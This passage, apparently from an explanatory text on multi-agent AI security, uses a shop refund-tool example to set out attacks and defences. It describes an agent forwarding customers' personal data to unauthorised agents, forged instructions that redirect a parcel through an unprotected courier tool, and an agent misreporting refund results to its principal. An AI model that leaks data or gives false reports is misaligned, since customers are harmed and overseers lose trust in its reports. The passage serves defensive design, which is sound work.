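Unsigned requests are still a problem when the tool does the checking. If R's company does not sign, the tool refuses R's requests, which protects the shop from paying false refunds but also blocks honest ones.

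The protection also covers less than a large carrier's checks do, because the refund tool protects the shop's refunds and nothing else.

### What happens away from the refund tool

R receives the customer's order history, which may include an address and a phone number. If R passes these details to an agent with no right to them, the refund tool gets no notice of it. Laws, Lazou and colleagues (2026) warn in *Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems* that agents can forward sensitive information without the original requester's knowledge. The service that holds the records can limit what R reads, but once R has read the data, no check at another tool can recall it.

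R may also have access to tools that nobody has protected. Suppose the courier's system accepts address changes from any agent that quotes an order number. A forged instruction could then send Alice's replacement parcel to a stranger, even if the refund tool still blocked bad refunds. Each owner has to protect its own tool, and an attacker needs to find only one unprotected tool.

Checks along the way would help in both cases. R's company could stop the forgery by verifying instructions before R disclosed anything or contacted the courier. Laws and colleagues propose signed records of every step, which would usually let an auditor identify the agent responsible. Auditors use these records after the event, so the records help settle who pays for the parcel but don't stop it from leaving.

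The reports sent back to P are another weak point. Liu and Yu distinguish an agent's authorisation from its later behaviour, and R can hold a valid grant and still misreport the result. If the tool refuses the refund and R reports success, P closes the complaint and the customer gets no refund.

The opposite lie could cost the shop money. Suppose the tool pays $200 but R tells P that the payment failed. P asks Alice to try again, and she signs a second, genuine grant. If the tool keeps a total only for each grant, it pays another $200. The shop can prevent this by also keeping a total for each order, and by having the tool send P a signed receipt directly instead of relying on R's report.
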